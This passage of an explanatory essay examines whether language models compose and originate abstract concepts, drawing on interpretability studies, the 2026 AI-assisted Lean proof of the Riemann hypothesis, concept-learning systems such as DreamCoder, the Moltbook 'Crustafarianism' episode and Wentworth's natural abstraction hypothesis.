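In the Future of Life Institute interview, Greene said that "brute statistical associations" would not be enough to describe his picture of Winston Churchill, a goat and a dog on roller skates in a rowboat. Leading general models now accept images as well as text and can describe strange scenes like this one.

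But this scene is easier than it looks, because all three passengers are wearing roller skates and are in the same boat, so a list of what is in the picture almost determines the description. It would be harder if the goat wore a hat, the dog wore skates and Churchill wore a scarf, because the model would have to keep track of who was wearing what. Declan Campbell and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o on simpler scenes of this sort in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024). The models made more mistakes when the objects shared features such as colours and shapes, which made them easy to mix up. Those models are two years old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones.

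Greene also thought that a general AI system would have to start with perception and physical interaction, because words alone would not give it an understanding of what an apple is. Language models developed in the opposite order, with text first and images later. Some small text-only models have the weakness he expected. When Radouane and colleagues gave their models the distance in kilometres between two places and the distance that counted as "close", the models' answers to questions about distance hardly improved.

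### Whether the model computes the middle step

A model that gives the right birth year for a film's director may have identified the director first, or may have gone straight from the film to the year. To find out which, Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes a text, using the logit lens. This tool converts the activity at any layer into a ranking of words, as if the model had to answer at that point.

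For example, one task was to give the Spanish opposite of "bogus", which is "auténtico". If the model finds the English opposite first, "authentic" should rise in the ranking at a middle layer, before "auténtico" does. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored this middle step as 1 divided by the intermediate word's best rank, so a word that got no higher than tenth scored 0.1.

In the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the English opposite usually appeared as an intermediate step before the Spanish word. For films, the lens showed no sign of the director before the birth year. Most examples clearly fit one pattern or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Accuracy was only weakly related to the pattern, and the model often answered correctly without a visible intermediate step.

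Whether the model used an intermediate step depended on how it represents the subject of the question and the answer. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but suppose, using invented values, that the model represents one film by (1, 2) and its director's birth year by (4, 3), and another film by (2, 5) and its director's birth year by (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) leads from the film to the year in both cases, so the model can skip the director. The better a single shift like this fitted a kind of question, the less evidence there was of an intermediate step. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between kinds of question (r² = 0.65), and four other open models showed similar results.

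A question that takes a person two steps can take a model only one. People use shortcuts too. Someone who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 no longer adds up eights. But a shortcut works only for the combination it was made for. A model that has learned to go straight from films to their directors' birth years can't use that shortcut to find the directors' birthplaces. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that compute the middle step to handle new combinations better, but didn't test this.

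The lens is also limited because it finds information only in a form that converts easily into words, so it could miss a middle step that the model represents in another way. But a second tool gave similar results, as did experiments in which Khandelwal and Pavlick altered the model's activity. Another 2025 study they discuss consistently found middle steps, although it tested different tasks, so nobody knows how often models take shortcuts in general.

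### Variables inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for something more like the slots that Greene's laboratory sought in the brain. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Suppose a model reads "dog tree dog, lamp fish lamp, cup moon" and has to supply the next word. They found evidence of three steps:

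1. In early layers, some heads replace each word with a variable that depends on whether words repeat, so "dog tree dog" and "lamp fish lamp" both become A B A.
2. In middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of variables and predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, a third set of heads looks up which word A stands for in the current group, and the model answers "cup".

To test whether the heads do this, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They worked mainly with a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Nobody had built the variables into the model, so training on text must have produced them. This result goes beyond Smolensky's reply to Fodor, which depended on a network that Smolensky had designed for the purpose.

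However, the variables stand for positions in very simple patterns. To identify who broke a promise to whom, a model must assign people to roles that depend on meaning, and it may use a different mechanism to do that.

### Small elephants and turncoats

A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Combining an adjective with a noun takes more than adding one property to another. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave models three tests of such combinations. The first tested whether an adjective could be dropped, as it can from "a new record" but not from "the alleged thief". The second covered cases like the small elephant. The third covered compounds such as "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which isn't.

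Dhar and colleagues tested 12 open models with 2 to 14 billion weights from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Training models to follow instructions often made their answers worse. On the first test, the score of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model fell from 78.0 to 18.0 on a 100-point scale. Larger models were not reliably better. Yet a simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activity predicted the right answers to the first two tests better than chance, and did about as well on all versions of a model. They concluded that the models represent the combinations but don't consistently use them in their answers.

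A simpler explanation for some of the test scores is that the models gave the same answer to every question. Three quite different models all scored exactly 78.49 on the first test, as they would if each had done this. On the elephant test, five of the 12 models scored 33.33, exactly the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the right answers were yes and half were no. If these models did always give one answer, their scores are little evidence of what they understood.

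The internal evidence also has a weakness, because a classifier can find information in a network that the network never uses. Yang and colleagues altered the network's activity to see whether the answers changed, but Dhar and colleagues did not.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

Smolensky's example in the previous section worked because the patterns for the two roles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. When the network multiplied the thought by the pattern for the chaser, the cat cancelled out and only the dog was left. Suppose instead that the role of the one chased is (1, 0). The thought that the dog is chasing the cat becomes

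[1 1; 2 2] + [3 0; 1 0] = [4 1; 3 2]

and looking up the chaser gives (5, 5). This is twice the dog's pattern, (2, 4), plus the cat's, (3, 1), so the network can no longer tell clearly who is chasing. Language models represent far more concepts than they have units, so their patterns can't all be at right angles.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. For two concepts with patterns a and b, their measure of interference is

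|cos(a, b)| / 2

where cos(a, b) is 0 if the patterns are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same direction. They recorded a model's activity for "author of *1984*" and for "birth year of George Orwell", and removed what was typical of each type of question. They then calculated the interference before asking the model for the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions whose parts the model could answer, so any failure was a failure to combine them.

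In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, accuracy fell steadily as interference rose. Across groups of questions sorted by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Models from two other families, with 7 and 14 billion weights, gave similar results. The measure also helped predict which facts a model would get right in English but wrong in another language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5, perhaps because that model had learned many facts directly in Chinese.

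Averaging over groups hides much of the variation between questions, so the measure is less reliable for a single question than the correlation suggests. Lu and colleagues didn't change the angle between two patterns to see whether the errors went away, so something else may cause both the overlap and the errors. They also didn't test reasoning models, which can write down the author's name and then deal with one fact at a time.

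If the method works for moral concepts, developers could use it to look for pairs that a model is likely to mishandle, such as a promise and an emergency, without writing a test for every pair. So far, the evidence comes only from factual questions and simple commands.

### Whether symbols are still needed

Griffiths, Lake, Pavlick, Webb and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks have removed much of the reason to think that the mind is a symbol system. The best evidence for symbols was that people combine ideas, come up with new ones and learn quickly, but networks without built-in symbols can now do similar things.

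They still think symbols are useful for describing the problems a mind has to solve. For example, a grammar can specify which English sentences are correct even if no speaker's brain contains the rules. They also point out that networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. A network's success may therefore come partly from symbols that people had already invented.

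The study of attention heads complicates their argument. If a model reasons well because it has developed variables, its success is evidence that such tasks require something like symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn could then reply that the network is just another way of building a symbol system. But the shortcuts that Khandelwal and Pavlick found don't fit that reply well, because the model gets the right answer with no detectable middle step. The evidence so far suggests that language models use a mixture of methods, and that which one they use depends on what they learned in training.

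In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) proposes building explicit concepts into language models, so as to rely less on what training happens to produce. Researchers currently look for a model's concepts after training, but only some of the features that sparse autoencoders find reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Shani admits that building concepts in would not guarantee that they combine by reusable rules. No shared benchmark yet compares the ways of building them in.

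The harness that Zeng and colleagues built suggests an option that uses fewer resources. An ordinary model writes its ideas down as a program and checks them. This works well in a game because the next move shows whether the program was right. A model that combines two moral concepts gets no such feedback unless people provide it.

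## Whether AI systems form new abstract ideas

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, which provides feedback that is not available for moral questions. Mathematics is therefore the best subject for testing whether AI systems originate abstract ideas or only use the ones people gave them. In 2026, AI systems helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It is harder to establish whether any system has formed a concept that people then adopted, as they adopted Lemkin's "genocide".

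### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, get rarer as numbers get larger, but they follow no obvious pattern. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below one million, roughly 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, as the claim that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to locate.

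In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in October 2026 that AI still couldn't make progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks after Tao's comment, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis working with Claude.

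He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the statement experts had already vetted for Lean's library of mathematics, and had run the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

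Other famous problems were solved in the same year. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that, under these equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

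### Who had which ideas

In an announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov used that method to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis by limiting how many solutions an equation can have.

The simplest version uses polynomials in one variable, such as x² − 9. A polynomial of degree d (the highest power of x in it) has at most d zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. So if every solution to some equation is also a zero of a polynomial of degree 60, the equation has at most 60 solutions. But a zero can count more than once. The polynomial (x − 3)² is zero only at 3, and mathematicians say that this zero has multiplicity 2. If a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity at least m at each of N solutions, then

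N × m ≤ d

If a polynomial of degree 60 has a zero of multiplicity 5 at every solution, there are at most 60/5 = 12 solutions. The skill is in building a polynomial of low degree whose zeros have high multiplicity.

The original Riemann hypothesis concerns whole numbers, which have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Calculus can detect a repeated zero, because the derivative of (x − 3)², which is 2(x − 3), is also zero at 3. But a whole number such as 12 has no useful derivative. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so the chain has a thousand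 lifts if X is one million.

Alpöge had seen how two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work toward a setting where something similar might happen. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts on 6 October with a step that Mowshowitz traces to an announcement by OpenAI, so part of the idea may have come from a rival company's work.

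This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. He also warned that parts of the timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that he could not fully judge. But mathematicians rarely give away credit for a result like this one, so his statement that the crucial suggestion wasn't his is fairly good evidence.

### What the proof combined

Earlier in 2026, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists its main tools as theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Mathematicians developed all three long before the proof. So far, the proof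 seems to fit Tao's second possibility.

Zador tried to measure how widely the proof's steps are spread across mathematics. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, and sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into those fields. A proof with its steps split evenly between two fields would score 2, and it would score less if most of them were in one field. The Riemann proof scored 12, and 29% of its links (cases where one step uses another) joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for the Navier–Stokes proof or for three theorems that people had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

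The measurement is rough because it relied mainly on the names of files and results, and Zador isn't a mathematician. The proof may also use more fields than it needs to. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as betting that most of the proof is unnecessary. Measuring a much shorter version in the same way would show how much of the breadth is essential.

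Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could reach such a proof without combining ideas flexibly. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Proving a theorem does involve a search, but if there were 1,000 known results to choose from at each of 20 steps, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible arguments, far too many for any computer to try. Something has to pick out the few combinations worth pursuing, and in this case Claude did some of that. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with "Move 37", a move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go that experts at first took for a mistake.

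The proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that current AI systems are generally bad at composing abstract concepts. It is weaker evidence about how reliably they do so. A system that proposes a hundred combinations and gets one right can still prove a theorem, because the checker rejects the other 99. But someone who asks an AI system for moral advice usually gets one answer and has no checker to test it.

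### Solving a problem and forming a concept

Riemann posed the question in 1859, and its exact statement was already in Lean's library, so Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to answer. Forming a concept is different because someone has to notice that certain things belong together before anybody has asked about them.

In mathematics, though, solving an old problem often goes together with forming a new concept. In the early 1830s Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved using ordinary arithmetic and roots. He studied the ways of swapping an equation's solutions with one another, and called a suitable collection of swaps a group. Mathematicians now use groups to study crystals, particles and much else unrelated to his equations. So nobody can rule out that the Riemann proof contains a new concept.

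The proof contains new definitions, in the way that a program contains whatever definitions its programmer needed. Maier puts the number of theorems and lemmas (smaller results that lead to a theorem) at about 819,000. But a definition that serves only one step of one proof is just a label, because a concept, as defined here, has to be usable in many different thoughts. The best candidate so far for a new concept is the long chain of theta lifts. It is currently a new arrangement of a known construction, and it would look more like a new concept if mathematicians began to use such chains to solve other problems.

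Mathematicians would first have to understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maier says that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein has started a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page second draft still reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements without fully proving any of them.

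In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining and checking them. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". New concepts often come from this stage, when someone sees that several awkward steps are instances of one idea.

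AI may do that work too, since Rubinstein already uses it to write explanations. The present lack of understanding is not necessarily a permanent limit on AI, especially since Tao's estimate of 2050 lasted only five weeks.

### Concepts that people took from machines

Some older programs did introduce concepts. In the late 1990s Simon Colton wrote a program called HR, after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, which made new definitions by combining and altering old ones. One of the new definitions was the refactorable number, a whole number divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6.

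The concept had some interesting consequences. For example, an odd refactorable number must be a perfect square, because its number of divisors must divide it and so must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Mathematicians published further results about these numbers, but it turned out that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined them in 1990 under another name.

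A simple program can form new abstract concepts by composition, as HR did without a neural network or training text. Finding useful ones is harder. For example, a program could define the numbers whose digits add up to the number of letters in their English names, but that concept, though clear, is probably useless. Colton had to give HR measures of what makes a definition interesting, and refactorable numbers are still a curiosity compared with groups.

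In knot theory, a neural network helped mathematicians form a more useful concept, but people did more of the work. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, together with mathematicians, trained the network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Nobody knew that the two were closely connected, yet the network predicted the signature well. The researchers then found that only three of the measurements had much effect on its predictions. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined these three into a single quantity they called the natural slope. Their first conjecture about it was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem that relates the slope to the signature.

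The network found a regularity that people had missed. But it didn't define the natural slope, and it would have kept making good predictions without that definition. People formed the concept because they wanted to state the regularity and prove something about it.

### Forming a concept by shortening solutions

A learner needs some reason to keep one combination of concepts and forget the rest. One proposal is that a combination deserves a name if having the name makes other things shorter to express. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, is a program-writing system that works this way. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of problems, and repeats three steps:

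1. It searches for short programs that solve the problems, with a neural network to suggest which operations to try.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in its solutions. If naming a fragment would make the whole collection shorter, including the definition of the new name, it adds the fragment to its library as a new operation.
3. It trains the network on its solutions and on practice problems made from the enlarged library, so that the network learns when to suggest the new operation.

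Family relationships make a convenient small example. The example is simpler than anything DreamCoder did, and it counts only symbols. Suppose that a learner has five basic symbols: PARENT, CHILD, MALE, FEMALE and OTHER, which leaves out the person one has just come from. One reads each expression from right to left. My brother is a MALE OTHER CHILD of my PARENT, so the expression for "brother" has four symbols. The learner has worked out five such words:

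| Word | With the basic symbols | With SIBLING added |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | MALE OTHER CHILD PARENT | MALE SIBLING |
| Sister | FEMALE OTHER CHILD PARENT | FEMALE SIBLING |
| Uncle | MALE OTHER CHILD PARENT PARENT | MALE SIBLING PARENT |
| Aunt | FEMALE OTHER CHILD PARENT PARENT | FEMALE SIBLING PARENT |
| Cousin | CHILD OTHER CHILD PARENT PARENT | CHILD SIBLING PARENT |
| Total symbols | 23 | 13 |

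The fragment OTHER CHILD PARENT occurs in all five. If the learner calls it SIBLING, the definition costs four symbols, one for the name and three for the fragment. The new total is 13 + 4 = 17, which is six fewer than before. In general, if a fragment has L symbols and occurs k times, naming it saves

k(L − 1) − (L + 1)

symbols. With only "brother" and "sister" to explain, k would be 2 and the saving would be zero, so the learner would have no reason to form the concept. It becomes worth having only once the learner has met enough relatives.

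The concept also makes new problems easier. Suppose the learner next has to work out "nephew". In basic symbols this is MALE CHILD OTHER CHILD PARENT, one of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible strings of five symbols. With SIBLING it is MALE CHILD SIBLING, one of 6³ = 216 strings of three. The extra symbol gives the learner more choices at each step, but the expression has fewer steps, so there are fewer possible strings overall.

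DreamCoder built concepts on top of other concepts in this way. When Ellis and colleagues gave it problems about lists of numbers, it formed an operation that finds the largest number in a list, used that to form one that finds the nth largest, and used that in turn to sort a list. The sorting program would have taken 32 steps if written using only the original operations, and the researchers estimated that finding it by blind search would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

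SIBLING abbreviates an expression that the learner could already have written, so it doesn't extend what the learner can express. Fodor could object that none of these concepts is therefore really new, but the same objection applies to "genocide", which Lemkin could explain to his readers in words they already knew. An idea that would take a learner 10⁷² years to find is out of reach in practice, even if the learner could express it in principle. If naming a fragment brings such ideas within reach, it changes what the learner can think about, even if the language's formal power stays the same.

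Compression leaves out some of what people want from a concept. It can only find fragments that already recur in the learner's solutions, so the choice of problems largely determines which concepts the learner forms. A learner that never had to describe families would not form the concept SIBLING. How much a concept shortens descriptions also doesn't always match how important it is. "Genocide" would be useful even if it saved nobody any words, because it picks out something that people need to recognise and prevent.

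Later systems use language models to propose programs. In 2023 Gabriel Grand and colleagues built LILO, in which a language model writes programs, a separate algorithm finds the recurring fragments, and the language model gives each fragment a readable name and description. The descriptions helped the model use the fragments correctly. Systems from 2025 apply similar ideas to the ARC puzzles. Eric Pang's system stores whole programs from earlier puzzles and offers the most promising ones to a language model as starting points. *ArcMemo*, by Matthew Ho and colleagues, has a model write reusable concepts in words after solving a puzzle. These notes raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by about 7.5% relative to the same model without them.

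The gain may be modest because language models already learn so many concepts in training. DreamCoder began with almost nothing, so each new concept made a large difference. A model trained on most of what people have written already has a name for nearly every concept that would help solve a coloured-grid puzzle, and it can often make up for the missing ones by reasoning at greater length.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

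Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a new version of the Riemann proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, proves the same statements and passed Rubinstein's checks. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, that volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. That would have removed only about 8%, and their version never ran. Nearly all of the original code was connected to the result, so Sernau's group had to rewrite the argument.

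A rewrite can shorten a proof by replacing many special cases with one general result, much as SIBLING replaced five copies of the same fragment. It can also take a more direct route or leave out steps that an existing tool can fill in. Only the general results would be something like new concepts. Jay reports that just 6.6% of the original belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which are well-established theories that Lean's library lacked. Much of the saving could therefore have come from tidier versions of old mathematics.

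Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when their theory of it is small enough to run in their heads. Newton, for example, explained the moon's orbit and an apple's fall with a single force. By this standard, 76,000 lines are still far too many, but a much better starting point than 17 million. The group also produced a longer edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanatory notes for human readers. The shortest version was evidently not the easiest to understand, so understanding must involve more than compression.

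### A religion on Moltbook

In religion, it is harder to tell what an AI system contributed because there is no proof to check. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to read them. Within days, accounts there were promoting a religion called Crustafarianism, with a website, scriptures and dozens of "prophets". Its tenets included "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable". The owner of one agent said that it had set all of this up while he slept.

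The religion's elements have familiar sources. Many of the agents ran on software with a lobster mascot, and lobsters moult, which explains the shell. When a session ends, the agents forget whatever they haven't saved to a file, which explains the reverence for memory. The creed, prophets and scriptures have many models in human writing. So does the joke, since the name echoes Pastafarianism, the parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Applying the form of a creed to the working life of a software agent is still a new and rather witty combination. Human religions also recombine familiar material, as Boyer's account of supernatural beings suggests.

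But a person may have come up with the combination. Owners write the instructions that give an agent its personality, and they can tell it what to post. People could also post directly while pretending to be agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the forum's 1.5 million registered agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. An agent that runs by itself posts at regular intervals, and instructions from a person disrupt that rhythm. Li could not trace any of the forum's most famous episodes to an agent that was clearly acting alone.

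## Whether human values are concepts a machine would learn

People already have names for most of what they value, so an AI system would only have to learn concepts such as fairness and privacy, not originate them as Lemkin originated "genocide". But language models start by learning to predict text, and nobody tells them which concepts to use. Step 5 of the argument about human values therefore depends on whether a system that learns to predict the world, or what people write, would also learn people's concepts of what matters.

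### Wentworth's hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks many different learners would arrive at much the same concepts, because those concepts summarize the world well. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in this sense, leaves out most of the detail about something and keeps what helps with prediction.

His clearest example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer soon can't predict what any one molecule will do. The observer can still use the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, because collisions don't change them. An alien or a superintelligent machine would have to rely on the same quantities, since the collisions limit what any observer can predict.

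Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game, generalises this. Suppose that a yes-or-no fact passes along a chain, and that each step reverses it with probability p. After n steps, the chance that the last report is right is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

which gives these figures:

| Chance of error at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
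| 1% | 99% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A long enough chain destroys all information except what each step passes on perfectly. A mouse running from a cat can ignore the movement of each hair on the cat, because it can't predict how those movements would affect it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost any other animal nearby.

Information that helps predict things far away or far in the future also tends to be available in many places. For example, anyone can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it. Something similar may be true of what people care about. If a woman loves her daughter, an observer could infer it from how she spends her money, whom she phones or where she goes at weekends. Knowing this would help the observer predict what she will do next year much more than knowing the exact state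 of her neurons at one moment.

A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict her behaviour without using a summary such as her values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth says that this simulation would contain her values just as her body does, but nobody would know where to find them. Real AI systems can't simulate every molecule, so they have to summarise. As evidence that they use familiar summaries, Wentworth points out that some networks developed a single unit or a simple pattern of activity that corresponds to trees, although nobody had taught them the concept.

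*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed. Image-recognition networks of different designs often develop similar internal parts, and the chess program AlphaZero developed concepts that human players use. But one of the first studies to compare networks closely also found features that appeared in only some of them. In another study, networks with the same design learned different ways to solve the same mathematical task.

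The theory also has gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that the Telephone Theorem describes what survives over an infinite distance, but people mostly care about things that matter at shorter range. For example, a gear's speed is useful to someone standing next to it but irrelevant in another galaxy. No theorem yet shows that different learners will adopt the same summaries. In the 2025 update, Wentworth calls the mathematics so far a foothold and says that how networks represent the structure of the world is still a wide-open question.

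### What people care about and "human values"

The hypothesis could be right about trees, families and promises but wrong about "human values". Someone who has the concepts of a family and a promise can understand what a person cares about. The concept of human values is about how people care, including which things matter to them, how much, and how they would settle conflicts between those things.

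*Alignment By Default* did not separate these claims clearly, as Wentworth later acknowledged. It compared human values to the branching pattern of a tree, as one part of the information that the concept of a human summarises. He now endorses only the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions, and says he is agnostic about whether human values are one too. He has given several probabilities, which refer to different claims:

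| Date | Probability | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 70% | Many systems trained to predict would develop a simple representation of human values |
| August 2020 | 10–20% | If so, further training on what people want would produce a system that pursues those values |
| August 2020 | About 10% | This whole route would work in the short term (perhaps half that in the long term) |
| After a summary of the hypothesis appeared in December 2021 | At least 85% | The hypothesis is true and covers the things people value |
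| June 2024 | 10–20% | The hypothesis basically fails, at least where it matters |

In his later comment, Wentworth said that he also meant the original 70% for the narrower claim about the things people value. The third figure roughly follows from the first two, since 70% of 10–20% is 7–14%. The three figures are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested them against a track record. But they show that even a leading supporter of the hypothesis thought a machine was much more likely to represent human values than to pursue them.

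### One set of concepts or several

John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the unique version, there is one set of natural abstractions, and people and AI systems will converge on it. In the useful version, the range of good abstractions is limited, but different learners may choose different ones. An AI system that learned enough of them would then probably learn the ones people use.

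An example from Chan and colleagues shows how two descriptions can both be good. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If one records their positions, each position gives information about the other. One could instead record the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other, and neither of those need give information about the other. Physicists use both descriptions. Similarly, one could describe a marriage by what each partner wants, or by what the couple want together and how far they differ. Either description would allow good predictions, but they suggest different ideas about whose wishes count.

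Differences between cultures are a problem for the unique version. Wentworth says they are the main kind of argument that makes him doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. For example, one community may let parents choose whom their children marry, while another thinks this is wrong. Both may have the concepts of parental authority and personal freedom but disagree about which should take priority. Their ability to argue about it is some evidence that they share concepts. But it is weak evidence that a machine would learn them, because human brains are alike and because empires and trade have spread ideas between cultures for centuries.

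On the useful version, a machine could learn both communities' concepts and predict both communities' judgements. It would then represent both sets of values, but that would not settle which set it should act on. Similarly, the learner in Kleiman-Weiner's model of moral learning can work out how much weight each person gives to family or to strangers without learning which weights are right.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, neglect religion, a very large source of disagreement. More than 80% of people are religious to some degree, but 86% of respondents to a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a movement that includes many people who work on AI safety, were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious. Alignment research typically uses examples such as staying alive, getting the right pizza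 or not breaking a vase. For a devout Christian or Muslim, reaching heaven may matter more than anything an AI system could provide in this life, and no training data can show whether someone got there. A devout Buddhist may want help in becoming less attached to preferences.

Miller is an atheist and put his confidence in any of these arguments at no more than 70%. His examples show how hard it would be to serve religious values, but they don't show that a machine would fail to represent them. Human writing is full of scripture, theology and accounts of religious life, and a system can learn what a believer means by salvation without finding out whether anyone is saved. Researchers who leave religion out of their tests would not know how well the system had learned religious values. In a reply to Miller, Wei Dai worried about the opposite mistake, in which an AI system serves religious values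 so faithfully that it locks people into their current beliefs. The two disagree about what to do with a value that may rest on a false belief, and representing the value more accurately would not settle that.

### Human concepts in a different kind of mind

A harder objection is that people share concepts because they have similar minds. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners converge on the same concepts almost entirely because they are similar to each other, and very little because of the structure of the world. If so, agreement between cultures, or between two networks of similar design, would be poor evidence that people and machines will agree.

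*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether a machine would learn a human concept depends on the kind of concept. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities. A better learner probably wouldn't replace the concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to tell which things are dogs. It might well replace today's concepts in physics, as people have replaced those of the ancient Greeks. Other concepts exist only because of something people do. The concept of a pawn comes from the rules of chess, so nobody could discover it by studying a small piece of wood.

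Many moral concepts are like the concept of a pawn. The concept of a promise would not help a machine that studied only molecules, but it would greatly help one that had to predict what people say after somebody breaks a promise. Language models have to make predictions like this about their training text, so it helps them to learn concepts that they might never have invented.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, expects human values to be among the concepts that machines are least likely to share. In a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he calls them "heavily reflective concepts", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective in this sense, unlike "apple". An AI system that never experiences effort might have no single concept of easiness, and might instead track which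 of several methods works on a problem. Much of what people value involves their own pleasure, pain and control over their future, so it depends on facts about human minds. Another critic of Wentworth's programme makes the same point about love and humour.

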